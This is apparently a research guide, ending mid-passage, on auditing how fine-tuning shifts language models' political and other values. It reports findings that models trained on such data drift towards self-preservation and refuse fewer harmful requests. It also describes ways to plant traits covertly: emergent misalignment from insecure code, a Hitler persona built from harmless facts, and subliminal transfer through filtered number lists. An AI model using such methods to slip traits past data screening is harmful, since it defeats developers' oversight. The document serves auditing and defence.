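| OpinionsQA, partisan score | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Political Compass, economic scale (−10 to 10) | 4.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

All the instruments show a shift in the same direction. The chat tone had the larger effect on every instrument except the open answers, where the academic tone did. An auditor can therefore compare the sizes of two shifts only if both were measured with the same instrument. Using two different kinds of instrument is still worthwhile, because a shift that appears on both is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

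### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test deserves particular caution because so many studies use it. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues tested what changes its two scores, using four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and ten versions of the instruction given with each of the 62 statements. Changing the instruction shifted the economic scores of all four models by more than chance would explain. Settings that control how a model picks its words, such as temperature, had little effect.

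The team then fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, a political and a neutral one for each of four tasks. For example, the political dataset for question answering came from political question-and-answer sessions, and the neutral one contained math problems. The neutral datasets produced a statistically significant shift in about four fifths of the comparisons with the original models, and the political datasets in about three quarters. With the instruction and settings held constant, fine-tuning changed between 27% and 60% of the answers, depending on the model.

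The researchers conclude that politically rich and neutral data did not shift the scores differently. This is true of how often the scores moved, but many pairs of datasets differed in their effects. For example, Llama 3's economic score moved by 3.2 points after training on mathematics and by 0.4 after training on political questions and answers. The team found no consistent pattern in which political data moved the scores more.

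The exact figures call for caution. If a model gave an unusable answer to even one statement, the team discarded the whole test, which probably removed some of the models that training had damaged most. The team also counted results from nearly equivalent settings as separate observations in its significance tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. It trained three copies of each model on one dataset and found no significant differences among the copies, but it trained only one copy of each model on each of the other datasets.

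The practical lesson holds despite these doubts, and the balanced economics data of Graham and colleagues supports it. Fine-tuning on that data moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 4.9 points on the Political Compass, slightly more than right-leaning data in the same academic tone did. An auditor who compared the model trained on right-leaning data only with the original model would have attributed the shift to the data's slant, even though balanced data produced a similar shift.

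### How the laboratories measure bias

The large laboratories have built their own tests to check whether a product treats political topics fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

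Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero, so the score is mainly useful for comparing models. The older models did worst, with 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced the least objective answers. The score's main drawback for auditing value shifts is that it measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that went from leaning slightly left to leaning slightly right could keep the same score.

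Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposing political sides evenly. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. On the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test covers mainly American politics and single exchanges. It could also miss a value shift, since a model may write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question about schools or diet.

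More recently, in October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) found no number of pairs, judge or margin of error for that result. The site ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own through two of the models, and an outside judge found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This sample is too small to confirm the 99%, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

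### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose that an auditor puts 200 forced-choice questions to a model before and after training. The share of right-leaning choices rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Training does not move every question equally, and the changes on the individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error, which measures how far the average change would typically vary with a different set of 200 questions, is

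0.20 / √200 ≈ 0.014.

Dividing the shift by its standard error gives z = 0.04 / 0.014 ≈ 2.8. If training had no effect, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur in 5% of audits, and one this large in about 0.5%. The shift is probably real, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07, so its size is uncertain.

Smaller shifts need far more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.02 at the 5% level, the auditor needs

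n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.20 / 0.02)² = 784 questions.

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the margin above it that gives the 80% chance. With only 200 questions, the chance of detecting the shift would be about 29%, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that none occurred.

Once each model has answered every question many times, adding new questions reduces the standard error more than repeating the same 200. Suppose the figures above come from 50 answers per question from each model. The variance of the changes is 0.20² = 0.04, and random variation in the answers contributes at most 2 × 0.25 / 50 = 0.01 of this. The remainder, at least 0.03, arises because training affects some questions more than others, and repetition doesn't reduce it. Unlimited repetition would therefore lower the standard error only from 0.014 to 0.012, whereas four times as many questions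 would halve it.

An auditor who treated the 10,000 answers from each model as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.007 and a z of almost 6. That standard error would be about right for 10,000 different questions asked once each. Graham and colleagues avoid this mistake by first averaging the five answers to each question. They then draw thousands of random samples of the questions, with replacement, and measure how much the average shift varies across the samples.

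None of this accounts for randomness in training. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the order of the examples and some of the starting values are random. Suppose that the shift varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a single run, the total standard error would be √(0.014² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.033, and z would drop to 1.2. With five runs, the standard error would be about 0.019 and z would be about 2. The confidence intervals that Graham and colleagues give for Google's Gemma 3 come from one training run, so they cover only variation between questions.

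A single training run is enough to establish that the resulting model has shifted. To claim that a dataset shifts models, an auditor needs several runs on that dataset and several on the control data.

Testing many topics creates a different problem. An audit of 18 topics, the number that Graham and colleagues used, involves 18 chances of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is

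1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60.

Answers on different topics tend to move together, which lowers this figure somewhat. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which for 18 topics raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3. The shift in the example, with its z of 2.8, would no longer be significant if it were one of those 18. This is another reason to name the deciding number in advance and use the separate topics to describe where the shift lies.

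### Three false readings

A statistically solid shift may mean only that the model has begun to voice opinions, not that its values have changed. Suppose the original model declines to take sides in 80% of its answers, which score 0.5, and leans right in the other 20%, which score 0.3, for an average of 0.46. If training only makes it stop declining, every answer will score 0.3, and the auditor will record a shift of −0.16 even though the underlying lean is the same. Terry suspected something like this in the models trained on sports teams. To check for it, the auditor should count refusals and neutral answers separately and compare the scores of the remaining answers. The audit should still report this change, separately from any change in values, because users would notice it.

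A model that has become less coherent can also appear to have shifted politically. In the forced-choice test of Graham and colleagues, the original GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time. A model choosing at random would pick it 50% of the time, which would look like a rightward shift of 20 percentage points. Random answering is a harder explanation to support when the score moves away from 50% or crosses to the other side. Their right-leaning model did cross it, falling to 42%, but its answers also became less consistent. It reversed its majority choice on 40% of the questions when the order of the options changed, compared with 18% for the original. A good score on a mathematics test does not rule out this kind of inconsistency. A more direct check is to include statements together with their opposites and see whether the model agrees with both.

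The last source of false readings is a judge with its own bias. A constant bias cancels out, because a judge that places every answer 0.1 too far to the left adds 0.1 to both averages, and the subtraction removes it. Errors that depend on something training has changed, such as tone, do not cancel. Graham and colleagues had four judge models score the same answers. The judges' scores agreed almost completely on the direction of the shifts but not on their size. GPT-4o put the right-leaning economics model at −0.14 and the left-leaning one at +0.24, while Claude Sonnet 5 put them at −0.21 and +0.15. An auditor using only one of these judges would have drawn a wrong, or at least unsafe, conclusion about which dataset had the stronger effect.

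Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 judged a pair of answers even-handed although one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user asked. To guard against such problems, the Algorithms+Elections Project used two judges from different companies, did not tell them which answers came from personalised accounts, and compared the differences it found with those between two runs under identical settings.

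Human raters provide another check, though an imperfect one. Anthropic found that two human graders agreed on even-handedness 85% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models may agree because they lean the same way politically, so it is worth recruiting human raters from both sides. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in the tested models' answers.

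## Predicting what a narrow, opinion-free dataset will teach

An auditor who can measure a model's stances could find out what a dataset teaches by training a model on it, but predicting the effect would take less work. Prediction is hardest when each example is readable and harmless but the examples together suggest a particular kind of person, such as a country music fan or an economist who distrusts regulation. The model may learn only the taste or the economics, or it may also pick up other views that such a person tends to hold.

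Interest in this question grew out of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful examples. In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of this broad misbehaviour disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. Since the code was the same, the misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about their author. Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. But all of this data was harmful in itself, and a careful reviewer could have rejected it.

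### Harmless answers on everyday subjects

Graham and colleagues asked whether harmless data could have a similarly broad effect. For most of their datasets, a Claude model answered each question from competing standpoints, so a right-leaning dataset and its left-leaning counterpart contain the same questions and differ mainly in stance. They trained GPT-4.1 once on each dataset, using 50 to 200 examples, and scored its answers on topics not covered in training. The table shows the average shift in lean score over ten ideological topics, where negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

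| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone: right-leaning | 200 | −0.20 |
| Economics, academic tone: left-leaning | 200 | +0.20 |
| Economics, academic tone: balanced | 200 | −0.05 |
| Economics, chat tone: right-leaning | 200 | −0.13 |
| Economics, chat tone: left-leaning | 200 | +0.16 |
| Practical business questions: right-leaning | 62 | −0.13 |
| Practical business questions: left-leaning | 62 | +0.15 |
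| Personnel advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |
| Taste for country music | 100 | −0.22 |
| Taste for pop, indie and hip-hop | 100 | +0.15 |
| Snobbish taste for classical music | about 150 | −0.03 |
| Open taste for all music | about 150 | +0.16 |

Most of these figures come from a rerun, but the one for personnel advice comes from the comparison the paper presents first. That comparison gives −0.19 for right-leaning economics and +0.17 for left-leaning economics.

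The shift reached well beyond economics. Training on right-leaning economics moved the model's criminal justice score from 0.65 to about 0.33. Answers about consumer preferences moved right by 0.18, but answers about leisure moved by only 0.05 and the neutral control questions by 0.02. A chat tone weakened the effect on open answers, and little of the rightward shift remained on most everyday topics. On forced-choice questions, however, a chat tone strengthened the effect of the right-leaning data, so an auditor should not treat a familiar assistant's tone as protection.

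Some of this data contains more opinion than a short description suggests. The personnel answers include claims that higher attrition among women is a systemic problem and that full-time office mandates burden carers, which many readers would recognise as a political position. The country music answers include a remark about filthy lyrics. The business answers, on questions such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, are closer to what a company might train on without concern. In the paper's main comparison, 62 business answers produced about three quarters of the shift that 200 economics answers did.

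Even training on balanced economics answers moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1, but their figures also fit the simpler explanation that the model learned to be balanced. It started to the left of neutral on all ten topics and moved most where it started furthest from neutral. It moved by 0.11 on criminal justice, where it started at 0.65, but by only 0.02 on cultural taste, where it started at 0.54. On OpinionsQA, the balanced model's answers came closer to those of both Democrats and Republicans. This is still a value shift, because users get different answers than before, but an auditor would probably be wrong to call it a conservative slant.

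The taste for country music had the largest effects on questionnaires written by people. The model's social score on the Political Compass went from −8.1 (strongly libertarian) to +6.1 (authoritarian). On the German Wahl-O-Mat, its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, rose from 24% to 89%. The Political Compass figure may exaggerate the change because Graham and colleagues counted only the model's most likely answer to each statement, and a small change in probability can flip that answer.

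Effects were much smaller on OpinionsQA, which uses the full probabilities. Its partisan score, which is negative when answers are closer to Republicans', fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after training on right-leaning economics and to −0.06 after training on country music. The models trained on left- and right-leaning economics differed most on questions about guns, family life and economic inequality, and hardly at all on race, automation and trust in science.

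The food-safety datasets tested a different axis, from scientific to credulous thinking. One contained accurate advice in a scientific tone, and another gave the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine. The wellness tone alone moved answers about health by 0.48 towards credulity, and answers about architecture by 0.53. It also made the model push back less against users' dangerous delusions, lowering its average score from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 means full pushback. Marketing copy for food supplements, in which every claim had research support, lowered the score to 0.59, and the right-leaning business answers lowered it to 0.51. A third food dataset contained false claims, so its much larger effects (pushback fell to 0.10) provide little evidence about harmless data.

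### Extreme answers and literal directions

Graham and colleagues also tested the models with 85 leading questions about race, Jews, transgender people and similar subjects, and a judge scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. In the rerun, the original model scored 0.14, the right-leaning economics model 0.40 and the country music model 0.64. When asked about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, not to discrimination. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model gave the argument that redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

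Slant explains only part of this. The model trained on balanced economics scored 0.29, more than halfway from the original model's score to the right-leaning model's. In the earlier run, the right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on a separate set of left-wing questions, scoring 0.31 against the original's 0.11. Training on dry academic answers of any lean seems to have weakened some restraint.

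Training on right- or left-leaning economics also shifted the models' choices between physical directions. The team asked 160 questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or to stir clockwise or anticlockwise. The original GPT-4.1 chose the options associated with "right" 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose them 54–55% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics 39–42%. Answers to questions about east and west did not change. There is no known link between conservatism and a preference for right turns, so this part of the shift looks like an association between words. It matters for an auditor mainly because it shows that some of what spreads isn't a plausible set of beliefs.

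### How far the result holds

The shifts were smaller on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Left-leaning economics moved the open answers by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04. But balanced economics moved them by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data, and scientific advice on food safety moved them by −0.03. The Gemma result is therefore decent evidence that left-leaning data shifts answers left, but very weak evidence that right-leaning data shifts them right. Forced-choice answers did move further right after right-leaning economics (−0.18) than after balanced economics (−0.07). However, Graham and colleagues describe no correction for option order on Gemma, and the lack of one had exaggerated the rightward shift on GPT-4.1.

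The effect does not require model-written text. The team also trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers published by American think tanks, and the model's answers moved by −0.07 with conservative and libertarian sources and by +0.11 with progressive ones. This material was openly political, so it is a poor test of covert data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. The think-tank examples were already in question-and-answer form, which may be why they shifted the model's answers.

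Graham and colleagues tested a remedy, adding 200 generic questions and answers on programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics examples. It worked better against the rightward shift, which almost disappeared, falling to −0.02, and remained statistically significant on only two of the ten topics, the environment and science. The leftward shift fell to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten. The team suggests that because GPT-4.1 already leans left, right-leaning data has to counteract that lean and loses more of its effect when diluted. A developer who tested the remedy only on right-leaning data would have thought it nearly sufficient.

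The kind of data mixed in also matters. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instructions weakened a planted trait, while clean examples similar to the slanted ones strengthened it. This strengthening requires a trigger that appears in the slanted examples but not in the clean ones, so it isn't a reason to expect mixing to backfire with ordinary business data.

### Bare lists

The economics and music answers contain reasons and attitudes as well as preferences. A list of names contains no reasons or attitudes, and the best-known political test of such a list did not produce the expected result. Terry had expected his Southern sports model to turn conservative and his coastal one to turn liberal. Both were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. He asked them nine questions, fixed in advance, and told them to answer each with a digit from 0 to 9.

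The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. After training, the probabilities spread across more digits, and their centre sometimes moved by several points. Both models became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. When Terry asked the Southern model why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, it sometimes defended the rating, sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right, and sometimes said it should have answered 9.

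The results may lack direction because the examples do not describe a believable person. Each asks for a favourite team and gives a different answer, whereas the music answers form a consistent taste. The link from Southern teams to conservative politics may also be too weak. Terry did not train a model on a comparable list without regional associations, such as favourite colours, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the teams from that of the format.

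Training on other lists has produced shifts with a recognisable direction. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, after training on outdated bird names from the nineteenth century, behaved as if it were still that century. It answered that the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

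The same team trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none was unique to him, but together they identified him, and the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable result for someone screening data, because no single row would justify an objection.

The Israeli dishes are the closest thing to a bare list with a predictable political effect. They point to one country with a well-known political conflict, which is a much stronger hint than the home state of a baseball team. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on a modified version of the bird-name list, and at most 10% of the answers showed a nineteenth-century persona unless the training data also contained similar modern examples. So the effect depends on the model as well as the list.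 Researchers have still run few direct political tests of bare lists. An auditor should expect that a list can shift a model's stances, but should not assume that the direction will match the stereotype.

### Style and ratings as the only cue

An informal experiment tested whether writing style alone can shift a model's values. It used 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, which a smaller model had rephrased in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A classifier labelled nearly all the excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass. Replacing half of the rephrased excerpts with Wallace's own wording reduced the effect but did not remove it. The result agrees with the food-safety finding that tone can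 convey a worldview, but it rests on a single questionnaire, which is sensitive to almost any kind of fine-tuning.

Another exploratory experiment tested whether a model picks up values from people's choices between answers. It used about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), excluding conversations on political and value-laden subjects, and trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each country's choices. The copies differed slightly in style, for instance in how often they used colons and question marks. On 2,556 survey questions about society and politics, no copy agreed significantly better with its own country than with the others. This is mild reassurance at best, because the model was small and a rater's nationality affects a choice between two hotel-booking answers far less than a taste for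 country music affects an answer about songs.

### Why a narrow dataset has broad effects

One explanation is that training makes the model act like the kind of person who would have written the examples. Betley and colleagues put this in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | data) ∝ P(data | persona) × P(persona).

A modern assistant would almost never answer only with obsolete bird names, so the data is much more probable if the speaker is from the nineteenth century. But a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds fits the data equally well, so the choice between these two personas must depend on how plausible each was before training. Pre-training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and probably none who are old-fashioned only about birds. Betley and colleagues also cite work on malicious medical advice in which the narrow version of the bad behaviour required larger changes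 to the weights than the broad version to fit the data equally well.

The same reasoning would apply to economics. A writer who consistently favours markets over regulation is more likely to be conservative about prisons too, and the model's training data includes many such writers.

Evidence from inside models supports this account, though it comes from harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing those directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the harmful data raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Vetter and colleagues also found that training on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception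 and manipulation, and weakened features related to the model's identity as an assistant.

The persona need not be coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training, besides making a darker character more likely, may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

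Another explanation is that stances on different topics share parts of the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left- and right-leaning versions of four open models on each of six topics and compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on every topic (general neurons), and about 0.65% differed only on particular topics. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on all topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected their own topic.

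The team then froze the general neurons during training. They report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%, whereas freezing random neurons did not. The 20% appears to be an absolute fall of about 0.2 on their measure of spread. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the measure fell by a third on average, from 0.63 to 0.42. It fell by about half after training on crime and by less than a tenth after training on science. Most of the spread remained, so changes elsewhere in the model must also contribute to it. The training data was openly political, so training on a taste in music may not affect the same neurons.

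The last explanation is that training weakens the assistant's habitual reserve. When Terry asked the original Qwen model to justify a rating, it tended to begin by saying that it had no personal opinions. A hundred blunt answers about favourite teams could teach it to stop saying so, whatever the teams were. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide broader support in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They measured 24 traits, such as sycophancy and power-seeking, and trained models to display one trait at a time. Whatever the target, Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift towards its base version, the model as it was before it became an assistant. This drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. The model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Data that targeted no particular trait caused a weaker drift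 in a similar direction.

Loss of reserve best fits Terry's results and the extreme answers that followed training on balanced economics data. It can't explain why training on right- and left-leaning answers to the same questions, in the same academic tone, moved a model in opposite directions. The direction must have come from the data, through a persona or shared political neurons.

The snobbish classical music dataset supports the persona explanation. The resulting model gave right-leaning answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment, which would be odd if training had simply moved the model along a single left-right axis. Graham and colleagues also think the models adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, though they say the mechanism remains unknown. The results for literal directions fit shared representations better, since an economist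 persona is unlikely to include a preference for starboard. All three processes could operate in a single training run, so a forecast based on only one of them will sometimes be wrong.

### The few-shot preview

No theory predicts the effect, so an auditor has to test the data on a model. The test that needs the least compute is a few-shot preview, in which the auditor puts some of the training examples in the model's prompt before fine-tuning and checks which way its other answers move. The steps below are the ones Graham and colleagues used, except for the last.

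1. Pick five examples at random and put them in the system prompt as samples of how the model has answered before, with an instruction to keep the same style and values on every topic. Without this instruction the preview is weaker.
2. Ask the questions prepared for the audit and score the answers, as for a trained model.
3. Repeat with several random draws and average the results. Graham and colleagues used five draws, which agreed closely.
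4. Do the same with control examples that answer the same questions without the suspected slant, and compare the two previews.

On new economics questions, the preview recovered most of the shift that training produced (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning data). On other topics, it came close for the left-leaning economics data, averaging +0.15 against +0.20 after training, but it missed most of the shift for the right-leaning data, averaging −0.01 against about −0.20. On criminal justice, the right-leaning preview moved 0.11 to the left, while training moved the model 0.31 to the right. The preview for classical music also moved left, by about 0.11 on average, while the trained model moved very slightly to the right.

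The amplification is the gap between the two shifts. It was about 0.04 for left-leaning economics and 0.19 for right-leaning economics, so an auditor cannot estimate the size of the effect by multiplying a preview by a fixed factor.

The control preview is worth running because of these misses. An auditor who had compared the right-leaning preview only with the original model would have seen almost nothing. But the right-leaning preview lies to the right of the left-leaning one on all ten topics, by 0.16 on average. The difference between the two previews gave the correct direction even where a single preview did not. A real audit will seldom have a mirror-image dataset, but another model can write balanced answers to the same questions for the control.

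Previews also miss the most extreme behaviour, so a clean preview is no evidence that a dataset is safe. Five examples in a prompt do not override safety training, and the largest gaps between the preview and the fine-tuned model occurred on outputs that safety training would normally suppress. Graham and colleagues confirmed this on the insecure code from the emergent misalignment research. On a scale where lower scores mean worse behaviour, the preview averaged 94 and the fine-tuned model 88. On a question about the model's one wish, the scores were 98 and 66.

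The preview looked more accurate for a dataset that trains a model to claim consciousness. On average, related views appeared in 27% of answers in the preview, compared with 32% after training. But the preview made large errors on individual views. It overstated the desire for more power (87%, compared with 51% after training) and understated approval of AI systems that improve themselves (50%, compared with 94%).

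### Other ways to forecast the effect

Hunter and colleagues compared forecasting methods more systematically. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the side effects of training in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance. Previews with eight examples scored 0.67 on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.16 on the assistant version. Most people fine-tune assistants, so the method did worst on the kind of model for which auditors would most often need it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the figures may not carry over to covert data because the data tested displayed its target traits openly.

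| What the forecast relied on | Rank correlation with the effects of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effects of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Training a cheaper model on the same data was the best prediction method. Two of the three models in the comparison were versions of the same Qwen model, which may have inflated the figure, and the balanced economics data shows that a second model can give the wrong size for a shift and even rank two datasets in the wrong order. But a trial run on a small open model costs little and can at least reveal a broad shift that nobody expected.

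System prompts did better here than in Graham and colleagues' work, which found that describing a persona changed the model's tone more than its views. On the consciousness data, telling the model to pretend to be conscious produced the related views in 82% of answers, far more than training did. Such overshooting doesn't affect a rank correlation as long as the order is right. An auditor can therefore use a system prompt to choose which topics to check first, but not to predict how much the model's views on them will shift. The auditor must also name the trait in advance, which is often impossible with covert data.

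People's intuitions about harmless traits may be no better than the models' forecasts. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their drive for self-preservation.

Once a few models have been trained, it may be possible to estimate the size of the spread as well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others. The two rates followed approximately the same line across models and training settings:

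Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the rate in the training domain and p_out is the rate in another domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose a fit to earlier models gave α = −0.8 and β = 0.6. A new model that shows the behaviour in 50% of its answers in the training domain should then show it in about 21% of its answers in the other domain. A model that shows it in 90% should reach about 49%.

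For a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so weaker training reduced the spread mainly by teaching less of the intended behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test political stances, so an auditor using their method on an economics dataset would first have to fit a line for each pair of topics, using several models trained on similar data.

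## Value signals spread across many examples

Someone who read enough of the country music answers could form an idea of the person behind them. Other datasets, such as lists of numbers or stories filtered to remove every mention of the relevant subject, give a reader no such clues. A model can still pick up a trait from these datasets if there are enough examples and they are, on average, slightly more typical of a model with the trait than of one without it.

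### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Their experiments share a basic design.

1. The researchers give a language model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt that tells it, for example, that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher produces data on something unrelated, such as continuations of number lists.
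3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait. With number lists, it discards every answer that isn't purely numbers in the expected format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student preferred owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without the system prompt.

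*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the teacher that favoured cats in 91.1%. Other traits pass on less strongly. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite in 65% of answers when it was the colour crimson and in 9% when it was the owl.

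Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the trait was a favourite tree, and when the training data was computer code or written-out mathematical reasoning instead of number lists. They also had a teacher trained on insecure code write out reasoning for mathematics problems, and kept only the correct and unobjectionable solutions. The student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor other language models could find signs of the traits in the data.

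Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text, and a strict filter kept only faithful paraphrases. The student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the teacher's preference. For eagles, the rises were 11.1 and 12.8 points. If political traits behave the same way, an auditor can't assume that text is safe because it argues against the position in question.

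### Why teacher and student must share a starting point

The number lists pass on a preference only to models closely related to the teacher. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably both trained from the same earlier version. This suggests that the numbers have no general association with owls, since any model should be able to learn one.

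Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, even if that output is unrelated to the trait that sets the teacher apart.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work through a closely related case in which the reason is easy to see. Let Δ be a small difference between teacher and student, in their case a vector added to the teacher's internal activity. The average push that training gives the student is then approximately FΔ, where the matrix F describes how strongly each possible change to the model affects its answers to the training prompts. The push points towards the teacher if its inner product with Δ is positive, and this is

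Δ · FΔ = Σ λᵢ δᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the strengths in F (its eigenvalues) and the δᵢ are the components of Δ in the corresponding directions. Neither the strengths nor the squares can be negative, so the push never points away from the teacher. However, it favours the changes that matter most for writing numbers, which may not be those that matter most for answering questions about owls.

The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It also doesn't predict how strongly the trait will appear, and it doesn't directly apply to a teacher made with a system prompt, because such a teacher has the same weights as the student.

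### The log-linear account

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give an explanation that covers prompted teachers, and also data that no teacher wrote. They leave aside what happens inside a model and look only at the probabilities it gives to answers. Their main assumption is that the probability of an answer r to a prompt p under a system prompt s approximately satisfies

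log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩.

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that represents the prompt and answer together. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. About 10,000 numbers per list are enough for a good approximation. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the work, earlier measurements found this structure in a range of modern models and showed that it emerged during pre-training.

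In this picture, a trait is a direction. If s is the instruction to love owls, the direction is v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ means that there is no system prompt. The log-linear score of a training example measures how far the example points in that direction:

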